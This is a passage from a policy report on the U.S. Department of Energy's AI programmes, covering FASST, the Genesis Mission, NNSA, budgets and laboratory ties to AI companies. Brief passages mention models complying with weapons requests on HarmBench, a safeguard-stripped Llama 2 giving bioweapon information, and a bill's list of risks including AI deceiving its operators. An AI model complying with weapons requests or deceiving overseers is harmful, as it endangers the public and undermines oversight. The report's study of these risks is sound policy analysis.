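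Argonne's researchers also tested GPT-4's reliability. Chemists can write one molecule as several different strings of text, so the team gave the model alternative versions of the same molecule and checked whether its answers changed. Performance generally fell, although the chemistry was identical.

The team also asked models the same question repeatedly and used entropy to measure how much the answers varied. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of the answers are option *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers gives 1.

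When the models predicted the products of chemical reactions, uncertainty measures of this kind rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one about 86% to 99% of the time. The models still did poorly on the task. A laboratory could use such a measure to flag answers for checking, but it would not catch a mistake that a model makes every time.

### A useful model and a safe one

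Laboratories use the word "evaluation" for tests of both usefulness and safety, although a high score can be desirable on a usefulness test but worrying on a safety test. A model that plans a chemical synthesis well is a better research assistant, but it could also be more help to someone making a weapon. Cappello and colleagues treat safety as a separate concern that applies to all four of their methods, and they note that few safety tests are designed for scientific uses of AI.

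*SciTrust 2.0* (2025), a set of tests for language models in science, shows that safety needs more than one measurement. It uses the WMDP benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and part of HarmBench, which measures how often a model goes along with harmful requests. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest WMDP score, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Galactica, a model built for science.

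FORGE, another science model, had relatively little dangerous knowledge but would often try to help an attacker. It had one of the lowest WMDP scores, but on HarmBench it was among the models most likely to comply with requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs. The WMDP score alone would suggest that FORGE was among the safest models. Galactica ranked near the top for both dangerous knowledge and compliance, which is more worrying.

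The two results need different remedies. Better refusals or a classifier might make FORGE safer, but training it on more chemistry to make it useful would also give it more to reveal whenever those safeguards failed. A laboratory that improves a science model therefore needs to repeat the safety tests, even if the earlier version passed them.

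## The FASST proposal of 2024

While NNSA was testing Claude for nuclear risk in 2024, DOE was also trying to become a large-scale AI developer. Under its proposal, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), all 17 laboratories would have built AI systems for research, energy and defence. Testing models for risk was a small part of the plan. A Senate bill would have authorised $12 billion for FASST over five years, but Congress did not pass it.

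### The case for a government programme

David Turk, the deputy secretary of energy, announced FASST in May 2024 at an AI exposition in Washington. He asked his audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Such a model would learn from experiments and simulations as well as text. A researcher might ask it for a new battery material, then make the material in a DOE laboratory to check the model's answer. DOE had already worked with Microsoft on a battery material that uses 70% less lithium, though only as a proof of concept.

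The department followed with a roadmap on 16 July. *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that the government "must develop capabilities for this key technology" and promised the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems.

Officials justified FASST mainly by pointing to work that industry was not doing. Helena Fu, then director of DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that FASST would address problems that private companies would not or could not invest in, including national security work and scientific discovery. A chatbot company, for example, has little commercial reason to train a model on the behaviour of ageing warheads, and no lawful way to get the data.

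DOE had some of the world's fastest supercomputers, about 40,000 scientists and an enormous store of experimental results, but it was behind in building large AI models. *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or* (Lockwood, 2024) contrasts FASST with the Exascale Computing Project, DOE's earlier programme to develop a new generation of supercomputers. DOE had set the direction in supercomputing and companies had followed, but industry led AI in investment, scale and innovation, and DOE would have to "jump on a train that is already moving". This account is less flattering than Fu's, but the two are compatible, because companies could be far ahead in general-purpose models and still neglect the problems DOE cares about.

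### The four pillars

DOE organised the proposal into four pillars. The first, AI-ready data, would have created a repository of scientific data in a form that models can learn from. DOE's particle accelerators, X-ray sources and genomics facilities generate huge amounts of data, but they manage it differently. Someone has to put the records into common formats, describe the conditions of each experiment and divide the data into tokens, the small units a language model processes. The repository would have held classified and unclassified data for government, industry and outside scientists, though presumably only people with clearances could have used the classified part. Lockwood complained that DOE had not made clear what "AI-ready" meant.

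The second pillar, computing infrastructure and platforms, would have produced energy-efficient AI supercomputers and improvements to ESnet, the network that connects the laboratories. Rick Stevens, who runs computing research at Argonne, expected about 200,000 researchers to use the finished models each day. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), quotes this estimate along with a warning that the models could "completely consume" DOE's existing supercomputers. Without new machines, AI would have competed for computing time with the simulations DOE already runs.

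DOE called the third pillar "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems", but most of it was model-building. DOE planned to build, train, test and validate frontier-class models that would learn the "languages" of physics, chemistry and biology, so it would be testing its own models. The clearest example of risk testing was NNSA's evaluation and red-teaming of AI models, which was already under way when Turk announced FASST.

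Some of the research in this pillar would have combined building models with testing them. DOE hoped that training large models would show how new and unplanned behaviour emerges as models grow, so that it could predict and manage that behaviour. The results might also have improved tests of commercial models, but DOE would first have had to build a large model to study.

The fourth pillar, applications, would have adapted the general models to specific tasks. The department's examples included cheaper batteries, fusion energy and cancer drugs, according to Utility Dive. Axios also listed modernising the nuclear stockpile, for which DOE could train models on classified data. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy consultant, warned Axios that keeping all such models at DOE would give an adversary a single point of attack. A thief who gained access to a model trained on many classified files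 might extract their contents without finding the files.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

On 10 July 2024, six days before DOE released its roadmap, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to establish FASST. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. An authorisation permits a programme and indicates how much Congress may spend on it, but Congress has to appropriate the money separately.

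The sum was more than five times the $455 million in the president's budget request, which Kaushik called a starting point. He thought FASST would need tens of billions of dollars over five years to compare with private investment, so even the full $12 billion would have been at the low end of his range.

Congress considered three texts that year: Manchin's original Senate text, the substitute that the Senate energy committee replaced it with in November, and the House's much cheaper *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

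| Provision | Senate bill, July | House bill, September | Senate substitute, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total authorised for the AI programme | $2.4 billion a year for five years | $300 million a year for six years | No amount |
| Research centres | At least eight, each with at least $30 million a year | At least two institutes, no amount reserved | At least eight, no amount reserved |
| Computing | AI testbeds and new classified and unclassified systems, no amount reserved | Upgrades, new systems and at least one data centre testbed, no amount reserved | Much as in July, no amount reserved |
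| Risk evaluation | A programme to evaluate and reduce risks, with a list of seven to cover, no amount reserved | A classification of risks and research on reducing them, no amount reserved | The same programme with nine risks, no amount reserved |
| Workforce | At least 10% of the money, and 500 new researchers | Training and hiring optional, no amount reserved | 500 new researchers, no amount reserved |

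In the July version, eight centres at the minimum rate would have cost $240 million a year, and the workforce share came to another $240 million. The remaining $1.92 billion, or 80% of the total, had no fixed purpose within the programme. The secretary could legally have spent nearly all of it on supercomputers and very little on risk evaluation.

The centres would have belonged to national laboratories chosen by competition. Each centre would have worked with universities and companies towards a research goal achievable within seven years. Five hundred new researchers also seems small compared with Stevens's estimate, cited by SIIA, that the laboratories would need about 2,000 more staff to build and evaluate the models and reorganise the data.

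The bill also shows what Congress understood by the third pillar. It gave the secretary five tasks, with a deadline of three years:

- develop the mathematics and computer science behind frontier AI
- build "best-in-class" foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses
- build AI defences against threats to infrastructure, energy security and non-proliferation, and against chemical and biological threats
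- research AI's risks, reliability and alignment, meaning whether a system behaves as people intend
- develop ways to release open scientific models responsibly and keep classified ones secure

The first three tasks build capabilities. The last two are safety work, but neither tests commercial models for weapons risk. The bill put that kind of work in a separate risk programme, under which the secretary had to consider whether AI could generate classified information, help create nuclear, chemical or biological threats, write malware, deceive its operators or act against human intentions.

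This list was broader than the role DOE accepted that summer in its agreement with Commerce, under which Commerce would lead unclassified tests of cyber risk and loss of control. The bill required the secretary to consult Commerce and the security agencies but did not specify which department would test for which risks. It also did not require companies to supply their models.

The Senate committee finished its work on 21 November with a substitute text that kept the programme but removed the $2.4 billion, leaving future Congresses to decide how much to spend. The committee also added two risks to the list, one of which was a model's vulnerability to data theft or tampering by hackers, and asked for at least one centre to concentrate on applied energy.

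The committee also added a section requiring DOE's counterintelligence office to write a policy for assessing the risk from visitors from hostile countries. In fiscal year 2023, about 40,000 foreign citizens had gained access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia. Having advanced AI models at the laboratories would have made them an even more attractive target for spies.

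### What respondents asked for

On 12 September 2024 the Department of Energy (DOE) published a request for information, which invites public comment before an agency settles its plans. Only one of the 16 questions concerned red-teaming and safety tests. Others covered data, computers, partnerships and staff. In one, DOE asked how it should weigh the benefits of publishing its models against the national security risks, and respondents gave very different answers.

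Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024), of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, warned in *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science* that a DOE model trained on the wrong biological data could help someone cause a pandemic. They wanted most biological data to stay open. They would restrict only data on sensitive subjects, such as how a pathogen spreads or evades immunity, and only for pathogens that could cause a pandemic or be modified to do so. Researchers with a legitimate need would be able to apply for access.

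They would also have barred DOE from supporting models likely to create such risks, unless a formal review found that the benefits outweighed the risks. In that case, the department could build the model but not publish it. They proposed that DOE decide which abilities would be dangerous, set measurable thresholds, then test each model before release and apply a remedy agreed in advance if it crossed a threshold. The remedies ranged from screening customers to stopping development. Setting the threshold before the test is a good safeguard for a department that examines its own work, because it makes a bad result harder to explain away.

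Hanke and colleagues opposed confirming a model's most dangerous abilities in a real laboratory. Testers could instead check whether the model's designs made a harmless microbe spread more easily. They also wanted DOE to test combinations of systems, which FASST would have brought together, since one model's output might become dangerous only when another model or an automated laboratory could act on it.

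Public Knowledge's *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) asked DOE to publish model weights so that outside researchers could examine the models and small companies could build on them without depending on a few large firms. The advocacy group accepted that some uses of AI call for limits on access, and recommended red-teaming, safety tests and phased release.

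Both submissions called for tests and for most scientific work to be open, but they differed over what should happen when a test finds a danger. Public Knowledge proposed no threshold above which DOE should withhold a model, and phased release offers limited protection once the last phase makes the weights public. Hanke and colleagues cite Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. Other people produced a version without its safeguards, and it was much more likely to give information about biological weapons. Their argument for secrecy is the stronger one for a model trained on data about dangerous pathogens, but it has little force against publishing a model that predicts the output of wind farms.

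The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) suggested combining the two positions by having DOE use safety test results to decide which parts of a model to release and how carefully to check users' identities. The Center also wanted DOE to design the tests with the AI Safety Institute and outside evaluators such as METR.

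SIIA, which represents nearly 400 companies, focused more on where DOE would run its models. It argued that the department could not reach the scale it wanted without commercial computing, and that many if not all foundation models were available only in commercial clouds. It recommended that DOE use several cloud suppliers to avoid depending on one, and common data formats so that laboratories could combine their results. It also promoted techniques that leave sensitive data where it is, as the weapons laboratories' federated learning does.

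Companies that sell software and cloud services had an obvious interest in this advice, and it is hard to reconcile with Public Knowledge's hope that FASST would reduce the country's reliance on private AI infrastructure. But DOE did move in the direction SIIA expected, and NNSA later approved an Amazon Web Services cloud for secret and Restricted Data.

On 13 December DOE reopened the comment period until 17 February 2025, four weeks after President Trump was due to take office. DOE's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) attributed the decision to "overwhelming public interest" and requests for more time. The notice still described FASST as a proposed initiative.

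### What became of the proposal

Neither bill became law. The House science committee had sent its version to the floor by the beginning of October 2024, according to SIIA. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Department of Energy AI Act*, lists the Senate bill's last action as placement on the Senate calendar on 21 November and shows no votes. Both bills expired with that Congress in January 2025, and the policy database AGORA lists both as defunct.

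Congress does not appear to have appropriated any money under the FASST name. In *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*, Dabbs (2024) reported in July that the initiative depended on Congress for funding. Lockwood wrote in November that FASST had no schedule. His account is a specialist's, not a budget record, so it is weaker evidence than the legislative history of the bills.

DOE continued to fund AI research at the laboratories through older programmes, even without a FASST budget. The September 2024 minutes of ASCAC, the committee that advises DOE on scientific computing, mention new awards for foundation models, automated laboratories and energy-efficient AI. FASST would have expanded some of this work.

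Lockwood now describes FASST as replaced by the Genesis Mission, under which DOE has continued to pursue AI computing and scientific applications. DOE also kept the plan to build models with outside partners. In December 2025, days after Trump created Genesis, it asked for comments on such partnerships in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025).

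NNSA's testing of AI models for nuclear risks did not depend on FASST either. But the Senate bill would have written a risk evaluation programme into law, so a president could not have revoked it the way Trump revoked Biden's directives on testing.

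## The Genesis Mission and what it builds

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. The mission takes over much of the FASST plan, under which DOE would combine its supercomputers, data, AI models and laboratories into one research system. The executive order let Trump start the programme without Congress's approval, but he still needs Congress to fund it. The order does not include a risk evaluation programme like the one in the Senate's FASST bill.

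Darío Gil directs the mission at DOE, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other participating agencies. The stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Scientific productivity has no agreed unit, so it may be hard to tell in 2035 whether the mission has succeeded.

### The American Science and Security Platform

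The mission's central product is the American Science and Security Platform, which should let researchers use many laboratories' resources through a single service. Section 3(a) of the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), lists what the platform must provide.

The Genesis Mission starts with computing power from the laboratories' supercomputers and secure commercial clouds. Researchers need it to train models, run simulations and query trained models. In slides dated 27 March, the Department of Energy (2026) describes an American Science Cloud connecting the laboratories' facilities, with the computing centres at Oak Ridge and Argonne among its first partners. ESnet, the laboratories' existing network, carries the traffic.

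The platform also needs data, and the order covers federal scientific datasets, company-owned data, and synthetic data from DOE's simulations. Preparing the data has been slow, as it would have been under FASST. Gil told FedScoop in November 2026 that teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to standard but that a "huge amount of effort" remained.

DOE and its partners will use the data to train foundation models for particular sciences, such as a model that predicts a material's properties from its structure. AI agents will use these models to explore possible designs, judge experimental results and run long sequences of tasks. Automated laboratories will let an AI system choose an experiment and have robots carry it out.

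DOE began paying for these parts in December 2025 with more than $320 million in awards, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). According to the commercial grants website Granted AI, the total includes 14 robotics and automation projects, 37 awards for datasets and models, and $30 million for an Argonne-led group building scientific models.

### One question through the cycle

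The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes the platform as "closed-loop". In a closed loop, the result of each experiment goes back into the model that proposed the experiment. One of the mission's projects, led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, aims to design better ways of extracting rare-earth elements, which are hard to separate because they are chemically very similar. The following example from that field, which uses invented numbers, illustrates how the loop should work.

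A chemist asks for a molecule that binds neodymium, a metal used in strong magnets, much more readily than it binds the neighbouring element praseodymium. An AI agent searches the literature and DOE's data and generates 100,000 candidates. A chemistry model predicts in a few minutes how well each would separate the two metals. A supercomputer then simulates the best 500 in more detail, which takes days.

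The agent sends 20 molecules to an automated laboratory. Most are those predicted to perform best, but a few are included because the model's predictions for them are uncertain, so measuring them will improve the model more. Robots make and test all 20. The model predicted that one molecule would take up neodymium ten times as readily as praseodymium, but the laboratory measures a factor of three.

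That failure is useful because chemists rarely publish molecules that did not work, so a model trained on published papers has too few examples of them. After retraining on all 20 results, the model lowers its estimates for molecules similar to the disappointing one and proposes another 20. If the loop works, two molecules in the first batch of 20 might separate the metals well, and six in the third. The Department of Energy appears to have had this kind of improvement in mind when it wrote of "self-improving AI models" in *Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), its December request for outside partners.

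Gil has described a similar sequence, in which AI systems would form hypotheses, design experiments, run simulations and analyse the results. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that he foresees research going a hundred times faster. The possible speedup depends on the slowest step. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

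Suppose a cycle takes ten weeks, with three weeks of reading, prediction and simulation and seven in the laboratory. Doing the first three weeks' work a hundred times faster shortens the cycle to 7.03 weeks, which makes it only 1.4 times as fast overall. Doubling the overall speed would also require the laboratory work to finish in just under five weeks. Making the whole cycle a hundred times faster would require it to fit into about 17 hours. Some chemistry experiments could perhaps run that quickly, but a test of how steel ages inside a reactor could not. The automated laboratories therefore matter at least as much as the models.

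A closed loop can also reinforce its own errors. If a badly calibrated instrument gives good readings for a useless family of molecules, the retrained model will propose more of them, and the same instrument will give those good readings too. Someone has to repeat a few measurements on different equipment to catch the error.

### The deadlines

Trump's order set a series of deadlines. The most important was 21 August 2026, 270 days after he signed it, when the secretary had to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" of the platform for at least one national challenge. The wording is as loose as NSM-25's on nuclear tests, and this deadline also depended on available money.

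DOE demonstrated the platform on 22 July, a month early, at a conference in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the audience saw a pre-recorded video, after several delays, and that some attendees were slightly disappointed. The video introduced a gateway where researchers can choose an AI model, generate an access key and start work without buying anything. It also covered simulation agents, laboratory datasets, and tools that connect models to scientific software.

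Much of the effort had gone into single sign-on, which lets a person from any partner institution use the platform with one identity. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge called it an administrative challenge as well as a technical one, presumably because each laboratory had its own rules for admitting outsiders.

DOE clearly met the deadline, but it is harder to say whether it demonstrated an "initial operating capability", because the order does not define the term and a video cannot show how a system performs when hundreds of people use it. FedScoop describes the platform's features but reports no result on a particular challenge, and the 278 research teams that DOE announced that day did not yet have access.

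| Due | Task | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | DOE submits at least 20 challenges to the science adviser | DOE published 26 about three weeks later. The date of submission is unclear |
| 22 February 2026 | DOE identifies computing resources | DOE's slides of 27 March name initial partners |
| 22 February 2026 at the latest | The science adviser coordinates an expanded list of challenges | The White House announced additional challenges in July |
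| 24 March 2026 | DOE chooses initial data and models, and plans how to add outside data securely | Three days later, a DOE group was still devising a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting |
| 22 July 2026 | DOE reviews robotic laboratories and production facilities | DOE does not appear to have published a review |
| 21 August 2026 | DOE seeks to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | DOE showed a video on 22 July. It is unclear whether this met the standard |
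| 24 November 2026 | DOE sends the president its first yearly report | The order does not require DOE to publish it |

The March entry does not prove that DOE missed the deadline, because the group's plan may have covered the whole platform, not just outside data. Gil said in February that his teams were on track.

### Security, vetting and access

Several provisions of the order concern security. Under section 3(b), the secretary must operate the platform so that it "meets security requirements consistent with its national security and competitiveness mission", including rules on classified information, suppliers and cybersecurity. Section 5(c)(iii) requires "uniform and stringent data access and management processes" for collaborators outside the government, who must also comply with privacy and export laws. Under section 5(c)(iv), the secretary must set procedures to ensure "the highest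 standards of vetting and authorization of users and collaborators".

Nothing in the order requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The six subjects that the yearly report to the president must cover include the platform's status and its partnerships with companies, but not the risks of the models. DOE can still run such tests, and its laboratories know how.

Vetting users and testing a model's capabilities deal with different problems. Suppose DOE trains a model to design proteins and gives access only to biologists whose identity and employer it has checked. The checks will keep out most people who might want to design a toxin, but they will not show whether the model can design one or how much harm a thief could do with a copy. DOE would want to know whether the model can design a toxin before deciding how strict the checks should be.

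The gap matters more for models that DOE intends to release openly. On 7 August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which will produce scientific foundation models with open weights. Once the weights are public, users do not need DOE's authorisation, so the protections in section 5(c) no longer apply and only a test before release could catch a danger. The biosecurity researchers who commented on FASST in 2024 had asked for such tests, with thresholds that DOE would set in advance. DOE may still adopt something similar for its open models, since the order does not prevent it.

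The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, took a hopeful view of the omission and called the order a timely opportunity to modernise oversight of dual-use research, meaning research that could be used for harm as well as good. The opportunity is practical because biotechnology is among the order's priority fields, and some of the mission's projects will build tools for designing enzymes or predicting the structure of RNA.

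In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026), Gil described red-teaming of the platform's defences, in which some teams use AI to attack the system while others use AI to defend it, and then improve the defences. This is sensible for a platform that will hold valuable data, and it resembles the tests that power companies can run on Mjölnir. It would not reveal whether a model inside the platform could help an authorised user do harm. On the wider risks of AI, Gil told an audience in February that he expected progress in fields such as fusion and quantum computing to win over people who worry about how fast the technology is growing. This argument relies on the benefits of AI and does not address the worry itself.

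### The challenges

DOE published 26 National Science and Technology Challenges in February 2026, each with a proposed use of AI. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) describes several of them in detail.

In energy, DOE wants to use AI to design, license, build and run nuclear reactors. It hopes to complete projects at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half, with people still approving the work. The mission's largest award, $60 million over three years, goes to this challenge. Idaho National Laboratory leads the project, Prometheus, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

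A challenge in basic science concerns particle accelerators, which physicists use to study the smallest constituents of matter. An accelerator has many settings that affect one another, and operators spend much of their time adjusting them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads a project to build a shared AI system that would run accelerators autonomously at several laboratories and help design new ones.

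In the nuclear security example, NNSA can't run enough experiments to meet growing demand because planning, documenting and analysing each one takes too long. DOE proposes an AI "facility operating system" that would schedule experiments, adjust them as they run and compare live measurements with simulations, so that each test yields as much information as possible. The proposal includes approval gates, where the system must wait for a person to approve the next step, and logs of the system's actions.

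The White House brought in other agencies and enlarged the list on 22 July 2026. According to GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*, the additions include drug discovery, led by the Department of Health and Human Services, and two challenges from NASA. NNSA and the Department of War will try to design weapons faster. Six agencies will work on detecting biological threats and tracing their source. This work is a defence against a danger that AI might increase, but it does not test whether a given model increases that danger.

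None of the 13 challenges that Nuclear News names is about AI safety or evaluating dangerous capabilities, though some include a kind of testing. For example, to speed up safety paperwork at nuclear facilities, DOE would need ways to verify what the AI system writes, because a mistake in a safety analysis could injure someone. This is reliability testing, much like the work on the power grid.

### The projects

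In March 2026 DOE invited laboratories, universities and companies to compete for $293 million. A Phase I award gives a small team between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). Phase II awards, for larger teams, were to be between $6 million and $15 million over three years, but Prometheus received four times that maximum.

DOE received thousands of applications, the largest response to any funding opportunity in its history, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). It selected 278 projects in July, fewer than one in seven applications even if "thousands" meant only 2,000.

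DOE and NNSA laboratories lead 87 of the projects, or 31%. Universities lead 168, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Many laboratories also contribute to projects that others lead. Livermore reports that it leads ten projects and contributes to 19 more. These figures count selected projects, and DOE reserved the right to cancel any selection before paying.

On 8 October the department announced 12 more Phase II projects worth $159 million, averaging about $13 million each, and six small ones. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin of its experimental fusion device. A digital twin is a simulation that engineers keep matched to the real machine. A group at MIT will use AI to speed up calculations of how quarks bind together, and Fermilab will use it to design microchips that survive in space or near intense radiation.

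The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, one more than the sum of the July and October figures. FedScoop reported in July that DOE had already allocated $250 million of the $293 million. October's $159 million brings the total to $409 million, which exceeds the original $293 million, so DOE must have found more money or counted some of the later years' payments separately.

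Of the 37 projects in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026), one concerns AI safety. In that project, a University of Arkansas team will study how well AI models in power grids withstand deliberate attacks. Nine of October's larger projects, on topics from enzyme design to geothermal energy, do not concern safety. At least one other project does. *UTA selected for landmark DOE AI initiative* (Lopez, 2026) describes work at the University of Texas at Arlington that should help ensure that research facilities can trust their AI.

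That makes two safety-related projects among the 47 in this count, and neither appears to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The count is a minimum, because it leaves out 250 of the 297 projects and because relevant work may not be apparent from a project's title. Brookhaven's list is a poor sample of the whole programme, since the lab takes part mainly in physics and computing projects. One of the 37 projects on that list is safety-related, which would imply about eight across the programme if the list were typical.

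According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*, every Phase I team must rigorously assess whether its use of AI speeds up discovery, improves predictions or leads to new insights. A team that designs enzymes could pass this assessment without examining what else its model can design.

### NNSA's request for help with weapons work

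NNSA was the first part of DOE to respond publicly to the order. On 1 December 2025, one week after Trump signed it, the agency issued a request for information called "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". It asked AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks to submit ideas by 23 January. NNSA (2025) said it aimed to develop nuclear weapons faster and strengthen efforts to prevent their spread.

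A summary of NNSA's *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025) shows what the agency hoped to buy or build. NNSA asked which advanced models could run in classified environments and how to fine-tune them there, how to prepare secret scientific data for training, and how to combine a general-purpose model with specialised models trained on NNSA's own data. It also asked about partnerships, prices and links to its classified supercomputers. The summary lists nothing on testing whether models might help someone else build a weapon.

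Skill at solving weapon problems would have been a warning sign in NNSA's work on Claude, but it is the purpose of a model for the agency's own designers. A capability test would still be useful for showing how much an adversary could gain by stealing the model, but a high score would be no reason to stop work on the model. Safety then depends almost entirely on who can access the model and whether anyone can copy it.

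NNSA is unlikely to have given up testing commercial models because of one request about something else. A request for information also does not commit the agency to anything, and the ideas it received are not public. But the funding supports the same conclusion as the request. According to Granted AI, Congress had separately given NNSA $115 million to speed up its missions with AI, along with $150 million for DOE's scientific models. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* lists six DOE offices in the $293 million call. NNSA is not among them, so AI for weapons work presumably draws on other funds.

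### The budget

Funding figures for the mission vary enormously because they include different things. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) adds up commitments from more than 15 agencies. The Department of War alone expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027, which had not begun at the time of the announcement. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities, promised $380 million for 20 automated laboratories. Companies have promised computing time and access to their models, which help researchers but cannot be spent on salaries.

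DOE's own share depends on Congress. For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Both chambers rejected the request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would allow at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. That is 39% of the White House's figure, though the comparison is rough because the request was for only one office.

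Without a final agreement, DOE and the laboratories have been operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps spending at the previous year's level. It is due to expire at midnight on 11 December 2026. Lawmakers had less than two weeks after their Thanksgiving break to agree on a budget or extend the stopgap.

A delay of a few weeks would do little damage to a three-year project that is already funded. Uncertainty is a bigger problem for DOE's planned second competition in fiscal year 2027, when successful Phase I teams can apply for larger awards. A nine-month project that began in autumn 2026 will finish in summer 2027, and a team with nothing to move on to may break up.

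In February Gil declined to give FedScoop an expected total cost for the mission. By November he was describing Genesis as a "decade-long endeavor" that could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. He also said he had no higher priority than Congress, which is understandable because one president created the programme by executive order and another could end it the same way.

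### The dispute over diverted funds

Some scientists fear that Genesis is growing at the expense of other research, both across the government and within DOE.

Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the $293 million call in April 2026 but worried that it came alongside a proposed 55% cut to the NSF, according to Liu (2026) in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. President Trump had asked for $4.0 billion for the foundation, down from about $8.8 billion, a cut more than 16 times the size of the call. Ramzanali pointed out that the NSF had funded much of the early research behind today's AI, and that the next advance might come from biologists or mathematicians whom a DOE programme would not support.

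If the administration is also trying to halve the budget of the NSF, a main funder of basic research, its claim to be doubling the productivity of American science is weaker. The proposed cut does not show that Genesis took the NSF's money, since DOE and the NSF have separate budgets and Congress does not have to accept the president's figures. The NSF replied that its work and DOE's complement each other.

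The complaint about DOE is more direct, with reports by November 2026 that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed the reports in an interview with the American Institute of Physics, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

The complaint is plausible. If an office with a flat budget of $8 billion raised its spending on Genesis from $300 million to $500 million, it would have to cut $200 million from everything else. DOE has had some new money, including funds from Trump's 2025 tax law, but a stopgap budget offers no growth and the Senate's draft offers much less than the White House wanted.

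Budget labels can make it hard to tell whether Genesis is diverting money from other research. If an accelerator physicist who was already using machine learning won a Genesis award to continue, money would have moved from physics to Genesis on paper, but the physicist would be doing nearly the same work. If another physicist, whose experiment has no use for AI, lost a grant to fund that award, the diversion would be real. Gil told FedScoop in February that he was only asking each field to consider seriously what AI could mean for it, not instructing physicists to "do AI". A researcher choosing between a shrinking programme and a growing one may find it hard to tell that request from an instruction.

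## The laboratories as customers, partners and examiners of the same companies

The Genesis Mission relies on companies for much of its computing and many of its AI models, partly because Congress has been unwilling to fund it on the scale the White House wanted. Several of those companies also supply DOE's laboratories with AI for everyday work and submit models to the government for safety tests in which the laboratories may take part. A laboratory can therefore be a company's customer, partner and examiner at the same time, which makes it harder to trust that its tests are independent.

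A laboratory is a customer when it uses a company's model for its own work, normally at public expense. According to Anthropic, Livermore extended Claude to its entire staff of about 10,000 in July 2025.

As a partner, a laboratory works with a company on a project, often without either paying the other. The company may supply computing or engineers' time, while the laboratory's scientists supply difficult problems and expert criticism. OpenAI says this feedback informs its future systems, so the scientists help improve the product as well as use it.

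As an examiner, a laboratory tests whether a model is dangerous or unreliable. The developer provides access to the model, and the government usually pays the testers. Los Alamos, for instance, used its own research fund to study whether OpenAI's o1 helped novices with laboratory work.

Companies do not always separate these roles. Anthropic lists both its work with NNSA on the nuclear classifier and its supply of Claude to Livermore as past projects in one multi-year partnership with DOE.

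### OpenAI's models on Venado

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related model on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer. The laboratory had already assessed how well o1 could reason, according to insideHPC's *Los Alamos and OpenAI Partner on National Security* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI presented the deal as part of its effort to work with the new Trump administration.

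Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network. By 28 August 2025 the machine was running o3, a newer OpenAI model, for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. Their planned work included studying how plutonium ages and ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). By then, staff across the national laboratories were regularly using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications.

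Taxpayers paid for Venado, a government computer, and OpenAI provided the model. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos announced what the model would cost or who would pay for it. They would have a financial tie either way, since a free model is a gift to the laboratory and a paid one is income for the company.

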